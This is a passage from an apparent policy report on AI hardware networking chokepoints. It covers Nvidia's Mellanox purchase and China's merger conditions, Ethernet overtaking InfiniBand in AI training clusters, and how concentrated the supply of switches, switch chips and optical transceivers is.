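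*Attestation* lets a device prove what it is and which firmware it is running. The checker sends a random number, and the device returns it with a fingerprint of its firmware, signed with a key that only that device holds. Nvidia lists this feature for its 400 Gb/s ConnectX-7 adapters. Attestation could show regulators that an adapter was genuine and still had its restricted firmware, but they would need new features to learn where the adapter is, how large the cluster is or what the chips are computing.

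An owner could also get around any limit in an adapter by connecting the AI chips through a different adapter. This is one reason to put the limit in the chip itself, as proposals to cap traffic between groups of chips do.

Nvidia objects to built-in limits. In the July 2026 report, it argues that tracking and throttling mechanisms in chips could introduce security weaknesses and expose the company to liability. It also gives an example of how mandates could hurt sales. After American legislators proposed mandatory features for its chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, had built-in vulnerabilities. This discouraged customers, although Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The company has an obvious interest in avoiding such mandates, but its warning is fair, since the proposal alone put buyers off. A limit built into a chip restrains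 only those who still buy it.

### Who has authority over Nvidia

The United States has the strongest legal position to compel Nvidia. The company has its headquarters in California, so American courts and agencies can fine it and prosecute its managers. American export law can also cover foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. Network equipment designed in Israel and manufactured in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence.

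Mellanox began in Israel, and its engineers still work there. The Israeli government could restrict exports from its territory, and losing those engineers would quickly damage InfiniBand, which needs new adapters and switch chips every few years. TSMC has manufactured Mellanox's chips in Taiwan since at least 2011. Taiwan could block their export, but a government willing to do that could also block exports of AI chips, with much greater effect.

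China has no authority over any of these stages, but it was a large market for Mellanox, so it could obstruct the purchase under its merger law. It used that power to protect Chinese customers from the kind of cut-off that a single American supplier makes possible.

### China's conditions

In April 2019, Nvidia notified China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) that it planned to buy Mellanox. *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), an analysis by the American law firm Akin Gump, reports that SAMR did not formally accept the filing until August. In February 2020, before the review period ran out, the companies withdrew and resubmitted their filing, which started a new review. SAMR approved the purchase on 16 April, six days after Nvidia proposed its final conditions.

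Nvidia and Mellanox did not compete with each other, so SAMR worried instead that Nvidia would use its power over one product to sell the other. The worry had some basis, because China depended on Mellanox even more than the rest of the world did.

| Market, by SAMR's figures | Company | Share worldwide | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
| Specialised network equipment | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
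| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

SAMR imposed seven conditions and, as Caixin Global (2020) reported, kept two of them confidential. Under the published ones, Nvidia had to:

- sell GPUs and network equipment separately, without forcing buyers of one to take the other;
- keep supplying both on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and let customers stockpile them for up to a year;
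- keep its products compatible with those of other suppliers;
- keep certain Mellanox communication software open source;
- protect its rivals' confidential information, and keep its GPU and network teams apart.

Zhitong's *NVIDIA is suspected of violating antitrust laws* (2024) adds that competitors were to receive information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of their release.

Akin Gump notes that SAMR had never guaranteed customers a chance to stockpile. The firm believes SAMR wanted this condition, and the one on open-source software, partly in case the United States tightened its export rules. A year's stock would let a Chinese operator replace failed parts and expand for a while after a cut-off. Open-source software would let the operator keep maintaining its programs and adapt them to other networks.

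One of the confidential conditions became public in December 2026, when congressional committees released Teter's testimony. Nvidia had promised to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel. According to ABC News, Teter believed the Chinese regulators feared losing access to the technology if the work moved to the United States, and said Nvidia had planned to leave it in Israel anyway. *Nvidia's secret deal with China* (Primack, 2026) reports Teter's view that the promise made no difference to export controls. That is probably right for controls on products, which can apply wherever engineers work. But the United States can also restrict what its own citizens and residents do for foreign customers, and such a rule would not affect most engineers in Israel.

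CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) says that the agreement helped state-controlled Chinese companies get around American export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia's chips. Primack explains that the agreement did not give these companies access to the banned chips, but let them combine weaker, legal ones with Mellanox equipment. He adds that Mellanox technology appears to have helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek's engineers do describe using InfiniBand, so the equipment evidently mattered. It is much less clear that the agreement mattered, because Nvidia wanted to sell to China and would presumably have done so wherever American law allowed, even without a promise to SAMR.

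### The case against Nvidia

On 9 December 2024, SAMR announced that it was investigating whether Nvidia had broken China's Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 conditions. The United States had tightened controls on advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment a week earlier, according to Israel Hayom (2025). Lim (2024) described the investigation as one of the "bargaining chips" China was collecting before Donald Trump returned to office. Nvidia told Caixin Global (2025) that it "competes on merit".

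SAMR published a preliminary finding against Nvidia on 15 September 2025, during a week of trade talks between China and the United States (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). Israel Hayom cited people who said the timing was meant to strengthen China's bargaining position.

The finding matters for any plan to use Nvidia as a lever because it concerned Nvidia's compliance with American law. As Nvidia describes it in the July 2026 report, SAMR found that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them degraded products, as US export controls required. China had made equal treatment a condition of the merger, so Nvidia could not fully satisfy both governments while it went on selling in China. In a statement quoted by Calcalist, Nvidia replied, "We comply with the law in all respects."

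The possible fine was 1–10% of the previous year's revenue. Nvidia's sales in China were about $17 billion, so a fine based on those sales would be between $170 million and $1.7 billion. The fine could be much larger if SAMR based it on Nvidia's total revenue, because Chinese sales made up only about 13% of that, according to Mondaq. Caixin Global cites the precedent of the American chipmaker Qualcomm, whose 2015 fine was based on its sales in China. Companies that breach merger conditions also risk orders to restore the situation before the merger, according to Mondaq. Separating Mellanox from Nvidia so long after the merger would be hard, and China could hardly do so itself, but it could restrict Nvidia's network business within its borders.

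The case then became part of a trade deal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a November fact sheet, states that China will end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain. An American official said this included the Nvidia case, according to SupplyChainBrain, while the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment. Yet Nvidia's July 2026 report still lists the preliminary finding as a risk and mentions possible orders affecting its networking business. Companies often leave old risks in such reports, so the case may no longer be active, but the listing suggests that Nvidia does not consider it safely closed.

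The conditions may also still apply. Akin Gump describes them as having a six-year term, which would have ended in April 2026. But under the text that Longport reproduces, Nvidia may apply after six years to have the conditions removed, and must keep to them until SAMR agrees.

China may have less power over Nvidia now than it did in 2020. Nvidia says the two governments' rules have effectively shut it out of China's market for data-centre computing. In the quarter to July 2026, its licensed shipments of H200 chips to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia therefore has fewer sales to lose in China, although it clearly hopes to return.

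### Competition policy and the chokepoint

SAMR's published conditions are mostly ordinary competition remedies. Separate sales let a customer combine Nvidia's GPUs with another company's network, compatibility makes the combination work, and open software makes switching easier. Each also helps customers train large models without InfiniBand. A government that wanted to use InfiniBand as a chokepoint would have to accept practices that a competition authority would normally try to stop.

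The non-discrimination rule conflicts with the lever even more directly, because a supplier that must offer everyone the same terms cannot refuse selected buyers. A regulator could exempt refusals that the law requires, but China had no reason to exempt those required by American law.

The US Justice Department has also looked into Nvidia, and Zhitong reports that officials were concerned the company might make it hard for customers to turn to other suppliers. Competition authorities in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea have asked about its GPU sales, how it allocates scarce supply, and its agreements with customers and partners. France's authority has collected information about the markets for graphics cards and cloud services. These inquiries mostly concern GPUs, whereas China's case grew out of a networking merger. But an order in any large market that barred Nvidia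 from tying its products together could weaken the link between its chip and network sales.

Nvidia denies that it locks customers in. It says its Ethernet line, Spectrum-X, uses standard protocols, supports RoCE and works with several network operating systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's AI networking moat is real* (2026). The article accepts part of this. It attributes Nvidia's lead to designing chips, networks, software and racks together, and argues that customers can become dependent on the whole system even if each connection follows an open standard. If this is right, a ban on forced bundling would change less than it seems to, because many customers would choose the full set anyway, and some of Nvidia's hold on its customers could survive the loss of InfiniBand's lead.

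A government that relied on this hold would prefer to deal with one supplier whose records covered the whole market, so it would have a reason to go easy on Nvidia's prices and to discourage new entrants. Customers everywhere would pay higher prices, including the great majority who posed no risk. Excluded buyers would have a strong reason to fund a rival. Nvidia makes a similar argument against export controls, warning that they encourage foreign customers to "design-out" American chips and turn to suppliers in China, Europe and Israel.

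Competition would weaken the lever less if all the competitors were subject to the same government. The US government could license sales by five American network companies much as it could license sales by one, though it would have more records to check and buyers would have more chances to evade the controls. So a government might break up a monopoly and still keep some control over exports, but it would lose that control once a capable supplier appeared outside its jurisdiction.

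## How Ethernet overtook InfiniBand in AI clusters

In late 2023, companies building AI clusters were spending more than four times as much on InfiniBand switches as on Ethernet ones. In 2025 they spent more than twice as much on Ethernet as on InfiniBand. Most switched by choice, without a government cutting off their supply. Whether InfiniBand is still useful as a lever depends on which buyers switched. If only the less demanding clusters had moved to Ethernet, a government could still use InfiniBand to reach the companies that train the largest models.

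### Market share

The market research firm Dell'Oro Group has tracked back-end networks since late 2023. Its figures cover worldwide revenue from switches in these networks, but not from adapters, cables or transceivers.

| Period | Ethernet's share of switch revenue | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Under 20% (InfiniBand over 80%) | |
| January–September 2024 | Under half | |
| 2025 | Over two-thirds | Ethernet more than tripled, InfiniBand grew more slowly |
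| January–March 2026 | About two-thirds | Ethernet more than doubled, InfiniBand more than tripled |
| April–June 2026 | Ethernet extended its lead | Back-end switch sales passed front-end sales for the first time |

The 2023 figure comes from a Dell'Oro statement in Converge Digest, and the 2024 figure from insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025).

Ethernet overtook InfiniBand sooner than Dell'Oro had expected. In January 2024, Dell'Oro Group (2024) forecast that InfiniBand would keep its lead and that Ethernet would gain 20 percentage points by 2027, which would have brought Ethernet to about 40%. By July the firm expected Ethernet to overtake InfiniBand "within the next few years", according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Networks to Drive $80 B of Data Center Switch Spending* (2024). Converge Digest's *Dell'Oro* (2025) reports that six months later the firm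 brought that date forward by a year. Ethernet was already ahead in the second quarter of 2025.

InfiniBand lost share while its sales grew. Suppose that in 2024 buyers spent $45 on Ethernet switches for every $55 they spent on InfiniBand. If Ethernet sales then tripled to $135 and made up two-thirds of the new total, InfiniBand sales would still have risen from $55 to $67.50. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) reports that InfiniBand kept growing through 2025.

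InfiniBand grew faster than Ethernet in early 2026 because Nvidia was shipping new 800 Gb/s InfiniBand switches with its Blackwell Ultra chips. According to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026), much of this demand probably came from owners upgrading existing clusters. Companies that already run InfiniBand tend to buy more of it, so they have more to lose from a cutoff than companies building from scratch.

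Ethernet pulled further ahead of InfiniBand in the second quarter of 2026, and sales of Ethernet back-end switches more than doubled in the third, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026). The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES (2026) reports that shipments of 1.6 terabit-per-second (Tb/s) ports passed one million. But by then companies were also installing Ethernet in volume in scale-up networks, where InfiniBand does not compete, so Ethernet's growth from the third quarter on is a weaker measure of how it is doing against InfiniBand.

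Revenue also depends on prices. If an Ethernet port cost half as much as an InfiniBand port, Ethernet would need 80% of the ports to earn two-thirds of the revenue. IEEE ComSoc (2026), an engineering society's blog, reports that Ethernet has overtaken InfiniBand in port counts too. Port counts can overstate Ethernet's lead, however, because some Ethernet clusters use extra ports to avoid congestion.

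None of these figures is specific to frontier training clusters. Back-end networks also connect chips that serve finished models, and a company could buy Ethernet for serving while it trained on InfiniBand. Still, insideHPC reports that Dell'Oro attributes Ethernet's growth to "large AI cluster builders", naming Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI. Several of these companies train frontier models, and some have described the networks they use.

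### How Ethernet caught up

RoCE had already brought RDMA to Ethernet, but the first large RoCE clusters had trouble spreading their traffic evenly.

An Ethernet switch usually has several equally good paths to a destination. It chooses one by hashing a packet's addresses and port numbers into an effectively random number. All packets in the same flow get the same number, so they follow one path and arrive in order. This works well in an ordinary data centre, where thousands of small flows spread fairly evenly across the paths. But AI training produces only a few flows, and each can fill a whole link.

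If eight such flows choose at random among eight paths, the chance that each gets its own path is 8!/8⁸, or about 0.24%. Almost always, at least two flows share a path and slow down while another path sits empty, and the chips then wait for the slowest flow.

*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta's engineers dealt with congestion. They assigned some routes centrally and improved the hashing. They also changed the program that assigns jobs to servers, so that less traffic crossed the slower links between islands. Lockwood notes that Meta also installed twice as much bandwidth between the lowest two layers of switches as the servers could use, just to work around congestion.

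Even when flows are spread evenly, several senders can overwhelm one receiver. The usual remedy in RoCE networks is DCQCN, in which switches mark packets when their queues grow and the receiver tells the sender to slow down. Meta's engineers could not tune it to give much benefit, so they turned it off and changed the communication software on the GPUs so that a sender waits until the receiver is ready. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) confirms that a cluster of 24,000 GPUs ran without DCQCN.

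These fixes worked, but they relied on engineers who controlled both the network and the training software. Later designs address the cause with *packet spraying*, which sends the packets of a single flow over many paths. In the example above, each of the eight paths would carry an eighth of every flow, and no path would be overloaded. The packets then arrive out of order, which standard RoCE handles badly, so spraying needs new adapters or new transport software. Amazon's loss-tolerant transport already used packet spraying.

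In 2023, AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Meta, Microsoft and others formed the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which put these ideas into a common specification and published version 1.0 in June 2025. Its transport sprays packets, accepts them in any order and resends only the missing ones. The specification also includes optional credit-based flow control, like InfiniBand's. StorageNewsletter's *OCP EMEA Summit 2026* describes a switch from the manufacturer Celestica that draws on the consortium's specifications.

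Ultra Ethernet can explain little of Ethernet's gain in market share, because Ethernet was already ahead of InfiniBand when version 1.0 of the specification came out. It matters more for later competition, since a new supplier can build to the published specification and expect its equipment to work with other companies' products.

Meta has since designed its own transport, MetaRoCE, which needs only basic features from the switches. As Meta (2026) explains, every packet carries the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiving adapter can store the data immediately even if packets arrive out of order. The adapters number the packets on each path separately, so a gap in one path's numbers means a packet was lost rather than delayed. The sender then resends only that packet, and the network needs no pause messages.

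Meta tested MetaRoCE on 64 servers with AMD GPUs, and it kept about 86% of its throughput when 1% of packets were lost. At that rate of loss, a run of 100 packets has a 63% chance of losing at least one, and standard RoCE would resend everything from the lost packet onward. The test was much smaller than a frontier cluster, and Meta was testing its own design. But the company announced that it would publish the specification and a set of compliance tests in October 2026, which would let other companies check the results and build compatible adapters.

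Switches with more ports also helped. In a network that runs at full speed throughout, every switch below the top layer uses half its ports to connect downwards and half upwards, so three layers of switches with *k* ports can connect *k*³/4 adapters.

| Switch | Ports | Most adapters in three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Quantum-2 (InfiniBand) | 64 at 400 Gb/s | 65,536 |
| Nvidia Spectrum-X or Broadcom Tomahawk 5 (Ethernet) | 128 at 400 Gb/s | 524,288 |
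| Nvidia Quantum-X800 (InfiniBand) | 144 at 800 Gb/s | 746,496 |

A full-speed cluster of 100,000 GPUs therefore needed four layers of Quantum-2 switches but only three layers of Ethernet switches. Patel and Nishball calculate that the fourth layer increases the number of transceivers by a third. A switch with more ports also saves equipment in the slower island designs that operators usually build.

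The Quantum-X800 closed this gap for InfiniBand. Broadcom's next Ethernet chip, Tomahawk 6, carries 102.4 Tb/s, enough for 128 ports at 800 Gb/s, so the two technologies are close again. Ethernet's advantage in ports was temporary, but it came just as companies were planning their first clusters of 100,000 GPUs.

### What InfiniBand still does better

InfiniBand switches can add up gradients as the data passes through them, a feature Nvidia calls SHARP. In the ring method, each participant in a large group sends almost twice the gradient's size in data. With SHARP, it sends its gradient once, and the switches return the total. For a 20 GB gradient on a 400 Gb/s link, this cuts the sending time from about 0.8 seconds to 0.4. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that Ethernet had no equivalent.

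The gain in a real training run is smaller. Engineers can often overlap the exchange of gradients with computation, and then halving the exchange time saves little. SHARP also doesn't speed up the traffic between experts in a mixture-of-experts model, because the switches have nothing to add up. And the sums needed for tensor parallelism usually travel over NVLink within a server.

InfiniBand also needs less work from the buyer. Nvidia tunes NCCL, the library that its GPUs use to communicate, for InfiniBand and for Spectrum-X. Patel and Nishball found that buyers of Broadcom-based switches needed skilled engineers to adapt NCCL before they got similar performance. Universities and small companies often can't afford those engineers, though Patel and Nishball point out that a company with $4 billion to spend on a cluster can.

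This may help explain who still chooses InfiniBand. Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, writes that many supercomputing laboratories and "more than a few AI centers" may still prefer it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes one such cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 servers. Each server has eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand links for exchanging gradients, and RoCE connects the servers to storage. Cutting off InfiniBand supplies would harm an operator of that size more than a company with its own network engineers, but a government would most want to reach the large companies.

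### Training frontier models on Ethernet

Meta provides the best evidence that Ethernet is good enough, because it trained its Llama 2 models on both technologies. One cluster used InfiniBand and the other used RoCE, which runs over Ethernet, and both had Nvidia A100 GPUs. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that RoCE scaled "almost as well" as the more expensive InfiniBand, up to 2,000 GPUs. But the clusters ran their GPUs at different power limits, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the network.

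Meta then had to decide how to build much larger clusters. According to InfoQ (2024), the company had four years of experience with RoCE but had never used it for more than about 4,000 GPUs, whereas its InfiniBand research clusters had reached 16,000. It decided to build one RoCE cluster and one InfiniBand cluster. Meta (2024) announced both in March 2024, with 24,576 GPUs in each. DatacenterDynamics reports that both used 400 Gb/s links and the same server design.

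In June 2024, Meta reported that its engineers had tuned both clusters to "equivalent performance" for large generative models, although they had designed the RoCE cluster to be quick to build and the InfiniBand cluster for full bandwidth throughout. Meta gave no side-by-side figures, and it has long promoted open Ethernet equipment. Its decision to train the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on the RoCE cluster is more convincing, because a poor network would have wasted weeks of work by thousands of GPUs. Meta trained some of the smaller Llama 3 models on the InfiniBand cluster.

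Meta trained the largest model on up to 16,000 of the RoCE cluster's GPUs, which reached 38–43% of their theoretical peak speed, depending on the stage of training. Patel and Nishball give 40% as typical for large training runs at leading laboratories on the same kind of GPU, so Meta apparently lost little or no speed by using Ethernet.

Meta's next step, a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings for Llama 4, was harder. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), which summarises a talk by Meta's engineers, lists congestion, trouble with the pause mechanism, poorly managed buffers and mismatched firmware among the problems. The engineers fixed these without stopping production training. Meta evidently concluded that Ethernet needed a better transport, since MetaRoCE does away with pause messages.

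xAI, the company behind the Grok models, went directly to Ethernet. It connected its Colossus cluster in Memphis with Nvidia's Spectrum-X, starting with 100,000 GPUs in 2024. AMD's *Comparative Analysis of Scale-Out RoCE Network Traffic Patterns and Loads* puts the cluster that trained Grok 4 at 200,000 GPUs. Nvidia said in October 2024 that the network sustained 95% data throughput, against 60% for standard Ethernet. Nvidia sells Spectrum-X, so the comparison flatters its own product, but xAI did train a frontier model on the cluster. Colossus also shows that a company can use Nvidia's GPUs at this scale without InfiniBand.

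Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs. Up to 8,960 TPUs communicate directly over Google's ICI network, and larger runs also use front-end networks. Amazon uses its own network adapters and transport protocol over Ethernet. In October 2025, it said that Project Rainier, a cluster it built for the AI company Anthropic, held nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips.

Cutting off InfiniBand would therefore not have stopped either company from training large models. But another buyer could not easily have copied their networks, because ICI works only with Google's chips and Amazon keeps its adapters for its own cloud. Meta's designs are a better guide to what other companies could do, because Meta used standard Ethernet and published much of what it learned.

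Companies rarely publish full details of their largest current networks. Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had scaled up clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs across several data centres and regions, and described Ethernet as the industry's growing choice for AI. Microsoft is also adopting Ethernet, according to Dell'Oro Group, although OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's systems and AMD lists it among the models that relied mainly on InfiniBand. Some frontier developers may still train on InfiniBand, but the largest clusters no longer depend on it.

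### How quickly a cutoff would have lost its force

Ethernet went from less than a fifth of the market to the lead in under two years. Meta moved even faster. In 2023, its RoCE comparison covered 2,000 GPUs, and The Next Platform reported that Meta planned Ethernet systems of 32,000. By mid-2024, it had trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs.

Both periods understate the work involved, because RoCE was already established and Meta had been running it for years. A buyer without that experience would have needed longer, unless it bought a ready-made system such as Spectrum-X.

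For large buyers, the switch probably saved money. Patel and Nishball found that Broadcom-based networks cost far less than InfiniBand, partly because buyers could use transceivers from any maker. In the first generation of Spectrum-X, each GPU needed an adapter that cost about $300 more and drew 50 watts more than the InfiniBand one. For 100,000 GPUs, that comes to $30 million and 5 megawatts. The servers for such a cluster cost over $4 billion and the whole cluster draws about 150 megawatts, so the adapters added less than 1% to the price and about 3% to the power. The engineering work also cost money, but several of the companies that paid for it shared the results.

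Cutting off InfiniBand supply would probably have sped up the shift to Ethernet. Dell'Oro attributes part of Ethernet's growth to shortages, which led buyers to look for more than one supplier. A ban would have given buyers an even stronger reason to switch, because they could not have waited for supply to recover. A ban on only some buyers would not have slowed Ethernet's development, because Meta, Microsoft and Broadcom would have continued that work for their own purposes. The excluded buyers could then have used the open standards and any of the products they could still get.

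The delay caused by an InfiniBand cutoff would have depended heavily on its date. In 2019, a cutoff might have delayed a large training cluster by about two or three years, since most of the European Commission's respondents saw no Ethernet rival arriving within that time. By early 2024, a company with Meta's skills would have lost perhaps a year. A company planning a new cluster in 2026 would lose little time to the technology itself, but it might have to wait for equipment, because Dell'Oro Group expects supply to limit sales of back-end switches for at least another one to two years.

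An order covering only InfiniBand would now mainly affect people who already own it and want to expand it or replace parts. An order covering all of Nvidia's network equipment would reach further, because Nvidia also became the leading seller of data-centre Ethernet switches in early 2026 (Liang 2026, *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches*). Buyers could still turn to Celestica, Arista or Cisco for switches.

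## Where network supply is still concentrated

A government that can no longer rely on InfiniBand to control large clusters might still find a chokepoint elsewhere in the network. Every large cluster needs switches, switch chips, transceivers containing lasers, and fast links within its racks. These parts come from different companies in different countries, and very few companies make some of them.

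### Links inside the rack

Nvidia's hold is strongest in the scale-up network. In a GB200 NVL72 rack, 18 NVLink connections give each of the 72 GPUs 900 GB/s of bandwidth, nine times what an 800 Gb/s network link carries. Each GPU has one connection to each of 18 switch chips, so it can reach any other GPU through a single chip.

The ports on Nvidia's GPUs work only with NVLink, so an owner who lost access to it would have to replace the GPUs as well. But NVLink gives a government little separate leverage. Nvidia sells the links as part of its GPU systems, so an order that stops GPU sales also stops sales of the links.

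Licensing could change this a little. In May 2025 Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own processors to Nvidia's GPUs or their own AI chips to NVLink switches. In December 2025 Amazon said its future Trainium4 chip would support it. An order to withhold NVLink switches could then affect AI chips that Nvidia doesn't make. However, Amazon uses its own link for its current chips and could return to it in a later generation.

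Google has used an alternative, its ICI network, for years. ICI arranges TPUs in cubes of 64, four along each side, and connects each chip directly to six neighbours. Optical switches join the cubes by redirecting beams of light, and 140 cubes make up a system of 8,960 chips. ICI works only with TPUs, so a company that wants it has to use Google's chips, as Anthropic does.

Other chipmakers can use open standards. In May 2024, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others announced a group to develop UALink, a scale-up link for up to 1,024 AI chips. The group published version 1.0 in April 2025, and by July 2026 HPE was shipping a switch that carries UALink traffic over Ethernet. Going from the group's founding to a product therefore took about two years, even with existing Ethernet technology to build on. A chipmaker also has to design matching ports into its AI chips, which usually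 means waiting for the next generation.

Ethernet is the other open option, and by the third quarter of 2026 companies were installing it in volume inside racks. Cooney (2026), in *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric*, reports that the switch maker Arista released reference designs in October and named AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft among its partners. In January, according to Converge Digest, Dell'Oro expected NVLink to remain prevalent in the near term, UALink to do well and Ethernet to win in the long run. Dell'Oro underestimated how quickly Ethernet would spread in the scale-out market, so Ethernet may also win inside racks sooner than Dell'Oro expected. These alternatives mean that the makers of other AI chips will not need Nvidia's links, but they do not help the owners of Nvidia GPUs.

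### Finished switches

Nvidia is also the leading seller in the scale-out network, by one count. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.1 billion of data-centre Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026, or 21.5% of the market. Arista had 20.7%, and Cisco had about 18%, calculated from IDC's figures. All three companies are headquartered in California.

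Yet Nvidia had a larger share in the second quarter of 2025, at least in the figures IDC published at the time.

| Quarter, as first published | Nvidia's sales | Nvidia's share | Arista's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $1.46 billion | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| April–June 2025 | $2.3 billion | 25.9% | 18.9% |
| July–September 2025 | $1.0 billion | 11.6% | 19.2% |
| October–December 2025 | $1.5 billion | 15.2% | 19.0% |
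| January–March 2026 | $2.1 billion | 21.5% | 20.7% |

A company can rank first even if its share has fallen. The remaining sales in early 2026 were spread over many companies, including contract manufacturers, which build switches to order for cloud companies. Contract manufacturers had 30.2% of the market in the third quarter of 2025 (Butler and Jirovsky, 2025, *Worldwide Ethernet Switch Market Grew 35.2% in the Third Quarter of 2025*), but IDC reports them as a group, so none appears in the ranking.

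IDC wrote in June 2026 that Nvidia was first "for the first time", although IDC's *Worldwide Ethernet Switch Market Grew 42.1% in the Second Quarter of 2025* (2025) had already put Nvidia well ahead of Arista. The likely reason is that IDC has since revised its figures for 2025. IDC says Nvidia's sales grew 192.7% in the year to early 2026, which implies sales of about $0.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025, half of what *Worldwide Ethernet Switch Market Grew 32.3% in the First Quarter of 2025* (2025) reported. IDC's four quarterly reports for 2025 also add up to $57.1 billion in sales of all Ethernet switches, but its *Ethernet switch market size and growth* (2026) gives $55.1 billion for the year.

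If Nvidia accounts for the whole $2 billion difference, it sold only about $1 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and had roughly 13% of the market, well behind Arista. Its share would have been 11–15% throughout 2025 before jumping to 21.5%. The original figures make Nvidia's position look erratic, whereas the revised ones probably show it growing.

IDC counts every Ethernet switch in a data centre, including those in front-end networks. Dell'Oro's ranking for back-end networks alone in the second quarter of 2026 was Celestica, Nvidia, Arista and Cisco, with Cisco gaining the most share, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. In 2025, Nvidia and Celestica together had nearly half of Ethernet switch sales in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro.

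Celestica is a Canadian contract manufacturer, and several of its competitors are Taiwanese. A buyer turned away by one of these companies could order a similar switch from another, often with the same chip inside. This would normally take months. With supply as tight as it was in 2026, a new customer might wait much longer, but the delay would come from a backlog that affects all buyers and would shrink as production caught up.

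### Switch chips

Switch chips come from fewer suppliers than finished switches do. Nvidia and Cisco design their own chips, while Celestica and Arista buy most of theirs from Broadcom, so the four leading sellers of finished switches rely largely on three chip designers. Marvell is a fourth designer, which Morgan lists alongside Broadcom and Cisco. In *AI Cluster Networking, Explained*, a newsletter article for investors, Sean (2026) treats the chip as the part that still limits supply, since switch makers have to order chips before they can deliver switches.

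All four switch chip designers have their headquarters in California. No single company could cut off a buyer, but the US government could by giving all four the same order, and it could extend that order to switches that Canadian or Taiwanese manufacturers build around American chips. Switch chips come closer than any other part of an Ethernet cluster's scale-out network to the position InfiniBand once had.

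If only one of the four refused to sell, a buyer could switch to another without much trouble. SONiC, an open-source operating system that Microsoft started for network switches, runs on chips from all four, so the buyer could keep much of its software. Losing all four would be far more serious. Competitors told the European Commission in 2019 that building a rival to Mellanox's network would take at least three years, and a new designer of top-speed switch chips would probably need about as long.

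But an excluded buyer may not need the fastest switches. Huawei makes its own network equipment, and Centec, another Chinese company, had developed a 25.6 Tb/s switch chip by 2024. That chip has a quarter of the capacity of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 but can support 64 ports at 400 Gb/s, the same as Nvidia's Quantum-2. Three layers of such switches can connect 65,536 adapters. An operator with slower switch chips has to buy more switches, transceivers and power, and will see more failures, but it can still build a cluster bigger than the one that trained Llama 3. It would most need a manufacturer able to make those chips in quantity.

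### Transceivers

Other countries, in turn, depend partly on Chinese companies for optical transceivers. Counterpoint Research estimates that Chinese companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the world's data-centre transceivers in 2025 and earned about 60% of the revenue. Innolight was the largest, with revenue that Cignal AI (2026) puts at more than $5 billion, out of a market of about $19 billion.

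Counterpoint Research ranks the American company Coherent second, with about 17%, and China's Eoptolink third. Cignal AI ranks Eoptolink second and Coherent third, perhaps because the two firms define the market differently. Both put two Chinese companies in the top three. Innolight also leads in shipments of 800 Gb/s modules, although Cignal AI found that Eoptolink, Coherent and Nvidia were closing the gap.

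Much like Mellanox in InfiniBand, China reached this position partly because other suppliers left the market. Most American and Japanese suppliers had left by 2020, according to Lightwave's *LightCounting reports leadership shakeups in optical transceiver market* (2023). Demand from AI clusters then made the business much larger.

The US government could hardly use transceivers to stop someone from building a cluster. Suppose 100,000 GPUs share a three-layer network that runs at full speed. Each GPU's adapter accounts for three links, one from the adapter to the bottom layer and one between each pair of adjacent layers. If every link is optical and each end has its own 400 Gb/s transceiver, the cluster needs six transceivers per GPU, or 600,000 in all. By Cignal AI's count, manufacturers shipped over 42 million modules of at least that speed in 2025, so the cluster would use about 1.4% of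 that year's shipments. The modules are also small enough to carry in a pocket, and most come from China.

China could hurt American AI companies by cutting off their supply of optical transceivers. If Chinese suppliers provided two-thirds of the units and stopped, the other suppliers would have to triple production to fill the gap. In Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America's multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026), the firm's Neil Shah says Coherent and Lumentum have advanced designs but lack the clean rooms and automated packaging lines to replace Innolight and Eoptolink within 12 to 24 months. Finished clusters would keep running until their spares ran out. New clusters would be delayed or need designs with fewer optical links.

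Cutting off exports would hurt China too. North American cloud companies are the main customers for Innolight's fastest modules, and a cut-off would give them a strong reason to finance other suppliers. Innolight and Eoptolink also have factories in Thailand, which would make an export ban harder to enforce without the companies' cooperation. Their modules also contain foreign parts, including signal-processing chips (mostly from Broadcom and Marvell) and many of the lasers.

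### Lasers

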